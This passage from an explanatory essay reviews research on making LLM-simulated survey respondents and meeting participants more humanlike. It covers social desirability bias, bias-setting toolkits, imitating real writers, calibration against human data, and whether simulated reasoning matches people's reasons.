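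In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salecha said the shift appeared after about five questions, and compared it to an average person suddenly moving into the 90th percentile for extroversion. Telling a model it was taking a personality test produced the shift from the start. Shuffling or paraphrasing the questions made no difference, and reversing them so that high scores were undesirable reduced the shift only a little. A test that asks one question at a time can therefore miss a bias that appears as the context grows, as it does in a conversation.

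Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested several changes of wording in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. Three models answered ten questions from a 2020 US election survey in the role of 5,441 invented respondents. Nine of the questions had a more socially desirable side. For these, the researchers calculated a *desirability gap*, or how much further the simulated answers leaned towards that side than real people's answers did. The gap can range from −1 to 1, and all three models had a positive gap on average.

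The table shows the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, and how each change of wording affected it. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically clear across the questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person, with some neutral rewording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
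| Reversed question (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Request for sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, removed about a fifth of the gap in two models. Asking for sincerity and promising that nobody would judge the answers is standard practice with people, but it increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by about a third. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning judgement may make a model more cautious, though they didn't test this.

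The third-person wording didn't help the larger Llama model, which tended to choose extreme answers where people chose moderate ones. On gay marriage, for instance, it already gave the socially desirable answer less often than people did, and the new wording moved its answers further from theirs. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so part of the gap may be political.

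In a simulated meeting, the equivalent would be to ask the model what the shop owner would say next instead of telling it that it is the shop owner. This is easy to try, but the survey results don't show that it would produce more objections in a conversation.

### Setting the strength of a bias

Another approach is to adjust agents until they show a chosen amount of bias. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) describes a toolkit that does this for four biases, including the *bandwagon effect*, the tendency to go along with the majority. The toolkit first measures each bias with versions of classic psychology experiments. Each question has five possible answers, scored from 0 (least biased) to 4 (most biased), and the agent's score is the average.

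The toolkit then changes the agent in one of three ways. It can add an instruction such as "level 60% out of 100%", retrain the model slightly, or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. For the last of these, the software finds the direction in which the activity shifts when a prompt calls for the bias, and adds a multiple of that direction:

new activity = old activity + λ × bias direction.

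A larger λ should produce a stronger bias. The rank correlation between the setting and the measured bias averaged 0.94 with this method and 0.86 with numbered instructions. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in the setting increased the bias. The instructions covered a wider range but changed the bias in larger, less regular steps. Control was much less reliable on the Wason card puzzle, with average correlations between 0.43 and 0.75.

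Ordinary persona descriptions worked poorly. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues changed a persona's job from pharmacy shopkeeper to economics professor, expecting the professor to be less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Only one of the four models, GPT-4o mini, behaved as expected.

In a demonstration closer to a conversation, agents read up to 15 gloomy posts and then wrote their own. Agents with a higher bandwagon setting wrote more negative posts, while telling agents to have "little" or "much" bandwagon effect produced no consistent order. This shows that the control also works on free text, but it is not evidence about how moods spread among people, because the researchers set the agents' susceptibility.

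CoBRA's four biases don't include positivity or primacy. In the high-street example, a stronger bandwagon setting might raise the effect of the opening from 0.06 to the human level of 0.10, but the fixed tone could stay at 0.29. Liu and colleagues adjusted only one bias at a time. Users of closed models can apply only the instructions. A researcher could tune the setting until the simulation gave the result she wanted, so Liu and colleagues recommend registering the settings in advance where possible.

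Simulated conversations should be as biased as human ones, not free of bias. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* points out that training a model to be less biased can make it less useful for studying how people's biases shape a society.

### Imitating real people's writing

Examples of real writing seem to help more than descriptions of the writer. Pagan and colleagues had nine models imitate social media replies and tested ways to make the imitations more human. Without these changes, a classifier could distinguish the imitations from real replies at least 85% of the time. Adding a persona made little difference and sometimes made the imitations easier to detect. Adding ten of the person's earlier replies reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10. Further training had mixed effects.

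Even the best versions of most models could still be detected at least 75% of the time, and differences in emotional language remained. The replies also became less similar in meaning to what the person had written. On the social network Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

The same conflict appeared when each model wrote 20 replies and the researchers selected one. The reply that looked most human was rarely the one closest in meaning to the real reply. Similarity to one real reply is a harsh test because people could reasonably say many things, though a bland reply that repeats the post's subject may score well. Still, a simulated shop owner who sounds human may raise the wrong objection, so anyone testing a simulation should check style and content separately.

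If she tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the real meetings, part of the match will be luck. She should choose the prompt using 50 of the meetings and test it on the other 50. She should take the same precaution with more specialised remedies, such as less agreeable agents, user simulators trained on real messages, or summaries built up speech by speech.

### Correcting the result with human data

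Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated results. In *heuristic validation*, a researcher shows that agents resemble people in one setting and then trusts them in a related one. This can be good enough for choosing which ideas to test, but it can't rule out a bias in the new setting. *Statistical calibration* combines simulated data with human data from the study itself and corrects for the difference between the two.

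In the high-street example, the researcher would simulate a copy of each of the 100 real meetings, using personas based on the people who attended. One common correction is then

estimate = human average + λ × (average of all simulations − average of the copies).

Suppose the copies back the closure 58% of the time and the full set of simulations 60%. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.406. The 20-point bias barely changes the estimate because it affects both simulated averages and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

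The benefit is a smaller margin of error, and its size depends on whether the copies predict which real meetings vote yes. If the correlation between the real and copied votes is *r*, and the researcher can run as many simulations as she likes, *n* real meetings become worth about

*n* / (1 − *r*²).

With a correlation of 0.35, the 100 meetings are worth about 114. She would need a correlation of about 0.71 to double their value.

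The gains so far have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 more human decisions. Another study reported gains of up to 14%. The correction also needs enough human data to estimate the agents' errors reliably, and that much data may be sufficient without the simulation.

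### Matching behaviour for the wrong reasons

Suppose the simulated meetings now match the real ones, with 40% backing the closure and objections equally common. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that this is not enough to explain the vote or change it. The same behaviour can have different causes. A teenager who posts nothing may fear being judged or may have nothing to say, and only the fear of judgement calls for a change to the platform.

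A shop owner who stays silent might be satisfied with the delivery plan, or he might be afraid of losing customers who support the closure. If he is afraid, the council could learn more by holding a secret ballot than by improving the delivery plan. A simulation with the right number of silent shop owners but the wrong reasons for their silence would lead the council to the wrong solution.

Kim and Boggust propose that researchers record each situation, the agent's stated reasoning and its action, then check the reasoning against what people in that situation say. They call a simulation *representationally adequate* for a claim if it preserves the differences in reasoning that the claim depends on. If a council only wants to forecast a vote, a simulation that matches people's behaviour may be enough.

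The proposal doesn't yet include a way to measure this, and both sides of the comparison are unreliable. A model's stated reasoning may have little to do with how it produced its answer. People don't fully know their own reasons either, and they may give the ones that sound best, so checking against their explanations could bring back social desirability bias. As one test, Kim and Boggust suggest editing a reason to see whether the action changes. If the researcher deletes the shop owner's fear of losing customers and the owner still says nothing, that fear probably wasn't what kept him silent.
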